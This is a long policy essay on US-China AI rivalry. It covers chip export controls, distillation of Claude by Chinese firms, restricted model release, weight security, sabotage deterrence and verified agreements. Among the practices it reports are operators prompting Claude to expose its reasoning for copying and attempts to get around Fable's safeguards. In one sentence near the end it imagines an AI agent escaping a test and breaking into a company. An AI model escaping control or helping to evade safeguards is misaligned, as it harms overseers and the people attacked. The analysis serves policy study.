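Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion after the H20 ban. China had provided about $17 billion, or 13%, of its revenue the year before. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia another $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects no loss of revenue, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. Its quarterly profit is $65.3 billion, so it can evidently afford the controls.

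Equipment makers are more exposed. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales this year, so the Match Act, an American policy, would cost a Dutch company money. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* puts the cost to the industry at hundreds of billions of dollars but doesn't explain how it reached that total. It also counts China's retaliatory limits on rare earths, which many manufacturers need, as a cost.

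The same essay argues that the controls raise the risk of Chinese action against Taiwan by helping to convince both governments that they are in a winner-takes-all race. China would also have less to lose from a war that destroyed TSMC's factories if it could no longer buy their best products. So far Beijing's main response has been to invest in its own chips.

The essay's prediction that export controls would rule out cooperation on safety has proved less accurate. The United States and China have since agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. Trump and Xi also discussed human control of military AI three days after Washington announced its new chip rule, even though China's commerce ministry had promised countermeasures.

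### Do they stop military use?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security says the controls are meant to keep China from getting chips that are "critical for military advantage". An essay in the Cairo Review objects that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no links to the army, and that no army would process secret data in a foreign data centre.

The first point has become weaker now that Chinese military units are adopting DeepSeek's models, but the controls are still badly suited to stopping particular military projects. The army laboratory that asked for H100s needed only 16, which a smuggler could carry in a van. An army that uses finished models needs far less compute than the company that trained them. Export controls can slow the development of better models for everyone in China, including the army, but they can't stop the army from using existing ones.

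The US government has also applied its rationale inconsistently. By May 2026 it had licensed 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies.

### What would have happened without controls?

Comparing Chinese AI before and after the controls isn't much help in estimating their effect, because ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first rules and changed the whole industry. Any estimate has to start from what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls.

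Without export controls, Chinese companies would certainly have bought more American chips, but probably not as many as their American competitors. McGuire found that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in data centres as Chinese ones. If the Chinese companies had put what they were already spending into Nvidia's chips, the American advantage in compute might have been about 7 to 1. McGuire thinks the chip shortage keeps their spending low, so the gap could have been smaller. The Institute for Progress's estimate, which assumes B30A sales to China, suggests an advantage of about 4 to 1.

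At 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute, a country with an eleventh of its rival's compute would be roughly 20 months behind. A country with a seventh would be 16 months behind, and one with a quarter would be 12 months behind. Strict controls would therefore add about four to eight months to China's lag.

This method overstates the lag, since Chinese models are only six or seven months behind. Smuggled and rented chips, efficient methods and distillation probably explain much of the difference between the estimate and the actual lag. They may also have reduced the effect of the controls, which could account for anywhere from almost none to most of the present lead.

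The next year should provide better evidence. If the November rule cuts off rented chips and Beijing still refuses to import the H200, Chinese developers will have to rely much more on Huawei. If their lag behind American developers then grows to 12 months or more, that will suggest that the loopholes had been helping them keep up, as Anthropic believes. If it stays at six or seven months, compute will seem to matter less than supporters of controls think, unless Chinese developers have made up the difference by copying American models.

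## Controls on access to models

Chip controls make it harder for a country to build advanced AI, but a government that can't build a strong model may still gain access to a foreign one. It can use the model through the developer's service, copy some of its abilities by distillation, or obtain the weights.

| Route | What the user gains | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Using the service | Whatever the safeguards allow, until the developer closes the account | Bans, identity checks and monitoring |
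| Distillation | A model of its own, with some of the original's abilities | Detecting suspicious accounts, hiding the model's reasoning, legal penalties |
| Stealing the weights | The whole model, permanently | Computer security, vetting of staff, a shortage of chips to run it |
| Downloading published weights | The whole model, permanently | A shortage of chips to run it |

### How distillation works

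A developer copying a stronger model starts with a model it has already pre-trained. It sends the stronger model a huge number of questions about something its own model does badly, such as programming, and records the answers. Then it trains its own model to answer the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes two variations, in which the stronger model writes training tasks for the weaker one or grades its attempts.

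The most valuable answers include the model's reasoning, because they also show how to reach the result. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that operators linked to Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba then allegedly used the results to train three versions of its Qwen model.

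Distillation is a normal technique, and American developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. They object when competitors secretly use it to copy their models, in violation of the developers' terms of service.

Distillation can't replace pre-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking it mostly affects post-training and the smaller updates between flagship models. A rough calculation supports him. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. If each one yielded 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, Alibaba would have collected about 300 billion tokens. It pre-trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion, or 120 times as many.

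Distillation also doesn't copy everything the stronger model can do. Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, conceded in April that copiers can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He said the copies could still appear comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks, which is another reason to distrust small gaps in test scores.

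Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate from the model, and a copier can leave refusals out of its training data. But safeguards also limit what can be copied. Anthropic's Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, routes questions about hacking and biology to a different model. Infobae reports that Z.ai tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, found its defences too hard to beat and turned to an older Claude model.

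### The accusations of 2026

In February OpenAI told a congressional committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models (Defense One, 2026). Anthropic published figures that month and much larger ones in September.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reported in February |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reported in February |
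| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reported in February |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

Anthropic says it identified the companies in February from internet addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The totals also don't show how much material went into training. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as the work of their own models, so part of the traffic may have served customers.

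Kratsios escalated the dispute in July by accusing Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3. Johnson (2026) points out in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that he didn't explain how the government knew. A Moonshot employee replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, the time between Fable's public release and K3's. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that several AI experts called the accusation political or reckless.

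The employee's reply is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 entirely from Fable, but it doesn't rule out copying late in training. Fable had also been briefly available in June, and Anthropic says Moonshot was harvesting other Claude models from May. Copying can also begin soon after a release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

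The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes an independent analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is suggestive, but a model could also learn to do this from Claude's answers on the public internet.

Moonshot says K3 improved because of changes to its architecture. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them, and Beijing has called such claims groundless. Critics say the American companies trained their own models on other people's work without permission. This weakens the companies' complaint about theft, but it does not affect whether distillation helps China catch up.

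### How much does China depend on it?

Anthropic says that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favours sanctions, is more cautious. It says the size of the distillation campaigns suggests that the technique is valuable, but that the public record doesn't show how much any one laboratory relies on it.

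The best evidence so far that some Chinese AI companies rely on distillation is that two of them were set back when copying became harder. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November Reuters report in The Business Times, cites people familiar with the companies who say that American safeguards helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and slowed Moonshot. Moonshot had reportedly begun copying models from Google and Meta instead.

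These sources are anonymous, and nobody has published a measure of how much delay the safeguards cause. Washington also restricted rented chips in the same month, so the two effects will be hard to separate, though Chan's distinction offers one way. If smaller updates become weaker or less frequent, the loss of American training data is the likelier cause. If smaller updates continue while flagship models slip, the shortage of compute probably matters more.

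Even heavy dependence on distillation would be somewhat reassuring to people worried about who reaches AGI first, because copying can keep a follower close behind but can't by itself put the follower ahead.

### Washington's response

Kratsios made his April concession in a White House memo that accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The memo commits the government to sharing intelligence with American developers, helping them develop defences and exploring ways to hold the copiers accountable. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, published a commentary interpreting the memo as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models.

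US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible and the networks that supply them with fake accounts. Officials would publish a list and vote on whether to restrict exports to the companies on it. The president could also freeze their assets but would not have to, which would leave room to bargain with Beijing.

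The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the bill in April, but it had still not become law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. A more modest bill from October would create voluntary standards for detecting distillation (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. As of October, the administration had also not used its existing powers to blacklist any Chinese developer over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

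Blacklisting would also burden American companies. Cloud providers would have to screen more customers, and firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models might not know whether they could keep using them. American developers now share little information about who is copying their models because they fear breaking competition law. Clarifying that law would be a less burdensome measure.

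### Bans on Chinese users

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but the ban is easy to evade. Resellers outside China run networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. A Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit and other security agencies have also used Claude despite the ban.

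Stricter enforcement means watching customers more closely. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. In March the company secretly began checking for signs such as Chinese time zones, but withdrew the checks after a researcher discovered them. A time zone is poor evidence that someone works for the Chinese state, and a ban based on one would mostly affect ordinary people.

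### Restricted release and who decides

A developer can also keep a dangerous model from nearly everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic says the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025.

Two months later, the US government took over the decision. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring US permission before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

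A warning from Amazon, which had found a way around Fable's safeguards, triggered the restrictions. Anthropic called the method simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and about 100 American organisations regained access. He lifted the remaining restrictions four days later, after Anthropic had promised to address security risks. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, but said this shouldn't become the long-term default.

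In *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Ghaffary and Eastland report doubts about whether export law gives the government the power to impose such restrictions. It is also unclear who should have that power. Anthropic knows its models best, but it is unelected and profits from access to them. It has itself argued that elected governments should be responsible for the most advanced AI. The US government is elected, but it acted through a private letter, and foreigners cannot vote in its elections.

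A democracy has a strong claim to keep a hacking tool away from a hostile army, but a much weaker one to decide whether a hospital in an allied country may look for flaws in its own software, since the hospital will suffer if an attacker finds them first. One solution would be to let the government veto dangerous users under published criteria that a court could review, and let developers choose among the rest. Allied governments could then apply on known terms. The June order based access on American nationality, so it treated British and Chinese officials alike.

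### Protecting the weights from theft

Controls on access to a model fail if a spy steals its weights. In a 2024 report, RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff and exploiting software flaws, and defined five levels of security. The highest is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND concluded that no developer could yet reach that level, and that doing so would take years and probably require help from national security agencies.

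RAND recommended limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights. A thief with an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could copy a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in a little over six hours, assuming each parameter takes up one byte. With a limit of one megabyte per second, the theft would take 32 days, giving guards much longer to notice.

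AI has become much better at hacking. A spy agency could deliberately use agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July. Defenders can also use them to find security flaws before attackers do.

The law has changed less. The Biden administration's diffusion rule would also have controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights, according to Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* (January 2025). The US government has since repealed the rule, which would have governed legal transfers, not theft. A Senate bill from September 2026 addresses theft more directly. It would require large military AI suppliers to report their protections against theft and disclose the most serious risks within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill might not cover Anthropic, because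 the defence department is moving its work to other suppliers.

### China's draft export controls

China now wants to control the export of its own models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a list of controlled exports, including 23 related to AI. Exporters would need a licence to transfer a covered model's weights, source code or training methods abroad. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds that a large model would be covered if it met any one of three thresholds:

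- **Training compute** of at least 10^26 operations. No Chinese model had reached this by October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
- **Size** of at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models qualified, including Kimi K3.
- **A global top-10 ranking** for performance, usage, safety or another measure. The draft doesn't say whose rankings count, so officials would have a lot of discretion.

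*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports a further condition, that the model was trained using "important data", which is data that might harm national security, the economy or public safety if leaked. Open-source technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source exports could get automatic licences. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and websites. The consultation ended on 15 November, but exporters have had to register transfers since the day the draft appeared.

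The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. Both motives are plausible. Sheehan and Singer found that Chinese experts were already worried in 2025 about the abuse of open-source models, and the compute threshold matches one in California's AI safety law. The exemption for online services also makes sense as a safety measure, because developers keep control of those services.

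But the exemption for open-source models is hard to reconcile with that motive, since published models are the easiest for a criminal group to obtain. Other parts of the draft, which also covers solar panels, gene therapies and chip designs, look like industrial policy. Exporters must already register any deal that would give a foreigner control of a listed technology. Beijing had recently reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore.

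The draft probably serves both purposes, and Xi Jinping has said that protecting intellectual property is a matter of national security. It would limit what leaves China but not what Chinese agencies do with a model at home, so it isn't strong evidence that the state would restrain its own use of AGI. Beijing could even use it to reserve a powerful model for itself. The final rules would be better evidence of restraint if they made open release depend on safety tests, because that would limit Chinese developers as well as foreigners.

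### Why open weights undermine these controls

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any government can use the model without an account or espionage. Open weights also spread the results of distillation. If one Chinese company uses distillation to copy part of Claude's ability and publishes its model, others can build on that model without contacting Anthropic, so blacklisting the first company won't stop them. American developers that publish strong models create the same problem for their own government.

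A government that has obtained a model must still pay to run it. Chip controls can limit how many copies it runs, though a small hacking unit may not need many.

Restricted release can keep a capability from other governments only until somebody publishes an equally capable model. That may not take long, since Z.ai said it had matched Claude Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic gave that model to its partners. A browser maker can fix its code and update most users in four months, but hospitals and power companies often take longer than that to install an existing fix.

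## Deterrence, sabotage and verified agreements

A government that fears a rival's AGI can try to build its own first or withhold chips and models. It can also threaten to disable the rival's project, or the two can agree on limits and inspect each other. Either a threat or an agreement could satisfy premise 5, that outsiders can prevent or delay the harm with acceptable drawbacks, without anyone having to win a race.

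### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and former Scale AI head Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. They therefore expect other governments to disable such a project before it is finished, and a government that anticipates this has little reason to start one.

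Hendrycks and colleagues describe a stand-off they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which governments deter rival AI projects by threatening to stop them before they succeed. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, which deters nuclear war through the threat of punishment after an attack. Under MAIM, the threatened responses escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and, at worst, wider hostilities. To keep the stand-off stable, governments would tell each other what these steps are, build data centres far from cities, avoid fortifying them and allow inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues intend this stand-off to last some years, until countries can verify what the others are doing.

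Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would work against any country's bid for dominance, but for now it would mostly restrain the United States, because American developers are ahead. "Superintelligence Strategy" accepts this. It rejects the Manhattan Project proposed by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) because Beijing could watch the site by satellite and would not wait for the project to succeed. MAIM addresses recklessness and aggression, but it would do nothing about a government that uses ordinary AI to repress its own people.

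For the threat to work, a government must be able to detect a dangerous project and disable it. It also needs a clear threshold for acting and a way to keep the conflict from spreading. Critics have found problems with all four requirements.

### Detecting a project and deciding when to act

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development, unlike a missile launch, is hard to see and can be mistaken for normal business. A country could hide a data centre or spread the work across several. Even if a rival finds a data centre, it may not be able to tell how capable the model inside is. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks himself edits, makes a similar objection.

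Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They say that most laboratories' security is too weak to keep out a capable spy agency. They add that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but under MAIM governments would also have to act on what little they can see.

Their suggested threshold is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that anyone could identify that moment. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he notes that AI's contribution to research grows gradually, so a country could keep taking small steps without ever clearly crossing the threshold. He also finds the argument for inspections circular, because governments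 are supposed to gain inspections by threatening sabotage but need them to know when to carry out the threat.

The two sides also disagree about how quickly a recursion would happen. Abecassis thinks it might be over before rivals could identify it and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts allow months or years. Suppose a government needs six weeks to confirm that a recursion has begun, two weeks to decide what to do and two weeks to act. With a ten-week response, it could intervene in a recursion that takes six months but would be far too late for one that takes a month. Abecassis would therefore set the threshold much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can see. This threshold would be easier to enforce but would mean giving up many of the benefits of advanced AI.

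Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threshold doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on US infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold is.

### Disabling it without starting a war

That example also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy, set out in a 2018 review of nuclear strategy, to argue that Beijing might not dare to sabotage an American project. If a vague nuclear threat protects the American power grid, it might also protect American data centres, which would make Beijing's threat to disable them less credible.

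Three researchers at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubt that either the United States or China could disable the other's AI industry. Mazarr recounts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that they concluded neither could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis thinks that more limited sabotage would only cause delays. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, and both projects continue more slowly.

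If sabotage only delays a project, a government that expects superintelligence to bring world dominance may go ahead anyway. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr add that abandoning a project leaves a government about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because a country that ignored it would have to spend heavily on protection, and because a threat aimed at the riskiest methods could push developers towards safer ones.

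Whether a delay is useful depends on which risk one is worried about. If each side delayed the other by three months a year, both would progress at three-quarters of their normal speed and the American lead would hardly change. People worried about loss of control might welcome this, but it wouldn't help those who mainly want to keep China behind.

Escalation is the most serious problem. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government studies the other's laboratories with near-paranoia and could start a war over a misreading. Hendrycks and Khoja think that agreed steps would give a rival time to back down. They also say that building superintelligence to dominate others is itself aggression, so sabotage would be self-defence. But this argument would reassure a rival only if it accepted that its own project was a bid for dominance, which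 the United States and China would each probably deny.

A country that openly tried to gain permanent superiority could expect its rivals to interfere, which is a good reason not to try. The evidence is much weaker that such interference would be reliable and limited enough to keep the peace, as a plan based on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would require.

### When a government might attack

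Another RAND analysis, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), assesses the likelihood of a preventive attack, one launched by a country that expects its position to worsen if it waits. It examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low. It also finds that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Since American developers lead, the United States would be the more likely attacker, trying to stop China from catching up.

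According to RAND's later version of the study, quoted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 430* (2025), the danger depends on how far leaders expect the balance of power to shift, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict is coming anyway. The risk is highest if they believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a lasting military advantage to whoever has it first.

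An example with invented numbers shows how these factors interact. A Chinese leader thinks there is a 30% chance that American AGI will let the United States dominate China, and that an attack would halve that risk. The attack also carries a 10% chance of nuclear war, which the leader considers twice as bad as domination. If domination counts as a harm of 1, the attack avoids an expected harm of 0.15 but adds an expected harm of 0.20, so the leader holds back. If the leader instead thinks domination is 60% likely, the attack avoids 0.30 and looks worthwhile. If the United States then makes its data centres so resilient that an attack would cut the risk by only a fifth, the benefit falls to 0.12 and the leader holds back again.

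Clark describes an awkward choice between leaving leaders uninformed about how powerful AGI might be and telling them, which could make them more willing to attack.

Two alternatives to MAIM also rely on making an attack less useful. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's version adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI, better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly over many small steps, with no single moment that gives one country supremacy. MAIM, by contrast, requires data centres to stay vulnerable. The choice between MAIM and these alternatives depends largely on whether one expects a sudden leap.

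Mazarr suggests making the AI industry more resilient by hiding and dispersing parts of it, but this would make it much harder for foreign inspectors to count chips when verifying an agreement.

### The bombing of Osirak

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a useful comparison because its long-term results are known. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. The UN Security Council condemned the attack, and Iraq could do little to retaliate. Historians disagree about whether the reactor would have brought Iraq much closer to a bomb. After the attack, Saddam Hussein's government began a larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered and dismantled only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

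The attack destroyed its target but probably made the next programme harder to find. An attack on an AI project could have the same effect, especially since a developer can keep copies of its models elsewhere.

The comparison with Osirak fails in other respects. Unlike Iraq, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Osirak was one building, whereas each country's AI industry has many data centres, most of which also serve ordinary customers. A reactor has to run for some time before it produces enough plutonium for a bomb, but nobody knows how much more computation would turn a strong model into a dangerous one.

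A closer comparison may be China's nuclear programme, which Hendrycks and colleagues note the United States seriously considered crippling in the early 1960s. It decided against this, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. If Washington held back from attacking a large country that did not yet have nuclear weapons, it would have even more reason to hold back now that China has them.

### What an agreement would limit

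A verified agreement would try to stop dangerous projects by consent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, is one of the most detailed proposals. It calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It says an American pause without China would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

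The proposal would ban any new training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban would cover almost all frontier development. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the limit, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 66 times. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

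| What the agreement would restrict | How inspectors would check | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Monitoring of chips in registered data centres | A secret data centre with unregistered chips |
| Groups of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored sites | Sales records, power use, satellite images, surprise inspections | Smaller groups of chips |
| Research into more capable general AI | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Ideas that researchers keep to themselves or test on small computers |

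The limit on research is the most controversial part, but if research continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100 chips would take about 18 days to do 10^22 operations and five years to do 10^24. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After three years at that rate, the same 16 chips could take about ten weeks to train a model as capable as one that needs 10^24 operations today.

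### How inspectors could check

Advanced chips are easier to track than software because so few companies make them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for goods covered by nuclear export rules. He proposes an international agency that would check each country's regulation of frontier AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear sites. Under his proposal, only countries that passed could import the best chips.

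Each chip would have a unique ID in a registry, and auditors would check chips' locations at random. Belfield also describes a way to check how chips are being used without seeing users' data. An auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could one day read a developer's code on site and report only whether the developer had complied.

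Belfield's main incentive, access to American chips, would be weak now that Beijing has kept out most of the H200s it could have imported. China might value limits on American developers much more.

Existing chips are a serious weakness in any agreement. Training a model in six months with as much compute as GPT-5 would take about 10,600 H100s, a sixth of the number that may have been involved in the Supermicro smuggling case alone. That many chips would fit in an ordinary data centre. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to find existing chips as well as track new ones, and they don't expect voluntary declarations to be enough.

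Limits on deployment would be even harder to check than limits on training, because the same chips can switch within a day from answering customers' questions to searching a rival's software for weaknesses. The 2024 pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is one such limit, and it has no inspections. An agreement to prevent dangerous training would avoid part of this problem, but armies and police could keep using the models they already have.

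### The proposal's own authoritarian risks

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse an agreement that centralises data centres, monitors training and tracks researchers. They list this among its costs, along with the loss of useful AI, the end of the American lead, and the danger that inspectors leak secrets. But they think the current course carries a far greater risk of dictatorship, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards.

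This is a reasonable answer to the fear that AI will concentrate power in a company or a single government, but it is less convincing about countries that are already dictatorships. American courts could stop officials from using a register of AI researchers to harass them, but China has no independent courts to do so. The United States and China would also be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, so China would help decide how long the rest of the world had to wait for better AI. Someone who fears repression most might reject the agreement for that reason, though it might be acceptable to people more worried about losing control of AI.

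### Can a government without restraint keep an agreement?

An agreement with China may be worthwhile even if premise 3 is true, because inspections could deter a reckless government from cheating. The Soviet government cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, but behaved differently when cheating was easier to detect.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, including 1,846 Soviet ones, and American inspectors stayed at the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years. The inspections ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. The agreement could work with an untrustworthy Soviet government because that government wanted American missiles out of Europe and would have found it hard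 to hide cheating.

Verification lets governments rely on a calculation about a rival's interests instead of trusting its character. Cheating is worthwhile if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the chance of being caught times the loss. If the gain is worth 20 and the loss 5, the other side needs more than an 80% chance of catching a cheat to deter cheating. If inspectors had a 20% chance of finding a secret project in each three-month period, they would have an 83% chance of finding one that took two years, but only a 36% chance of finding one that took six months.

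These numbers are invented, but they illustrate two reasons why AI is harder to control by agreement than missiles. The first is that a government that believes AGI will bring world dominance expects an enormous gain from cheating, so inspections have to be almost perfect. The second is that a country could resume large-scale training quickly, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge, because their proposal would leave existing chips in place. A government that believes AGI would ruin its owner expects to gain less from cheating, so inspections can be less strict in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

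China's political system would also make some checks less useful. Whistleblowers and journalists are more likely to expose a secret American project than a Chinese one, so inspectors in China would have to rely more on evidence from chips, power use and satellite images. Beijing also has reasons to doubt Washington, because an American president can abandon a predecessor's promise. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran even though inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Chinese negotiators would want some protection against a similar withdrawal.

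Someone must respond to any violation that inspections detect. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go as far as disrupting the project. Their agreement therefore also depends partly on the threat of sabotage, although sabotage would follow a breach of rules both sides had accepted. Hendrycks and Khoja start from sabotage, but they also see deterrence as a path to enforceable agreements. The two groups disagree mainly about how early to set the limit and whether governments should agree to it first.

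### Where talks between Washington and Beijing stand

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The most practical result since then is a hotline for AI incidents. The two governments agreed in September 2026, the month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met, to set it up. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese company, which Beijing might take for an attack by the US government. Washington could explain quickly, though Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it. When the two leaders met again in November, they discussed human control of military AI but announced no way to verify it.

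China has also proposed an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which might have its headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for global dominance in AI. China presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share AI with poorer countries. The proposal included no inspections or limits on training, so it would do little to reassure people who fear a secret Chinese project. The US government opposes giving international bodies control over AI.

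Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, but the United States and China did not. The Next Web reported that the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Scher and colleagues would start with similar confidence-building measures, but a limit on training would also require the United States and China to tell each other where their advanced chips are.
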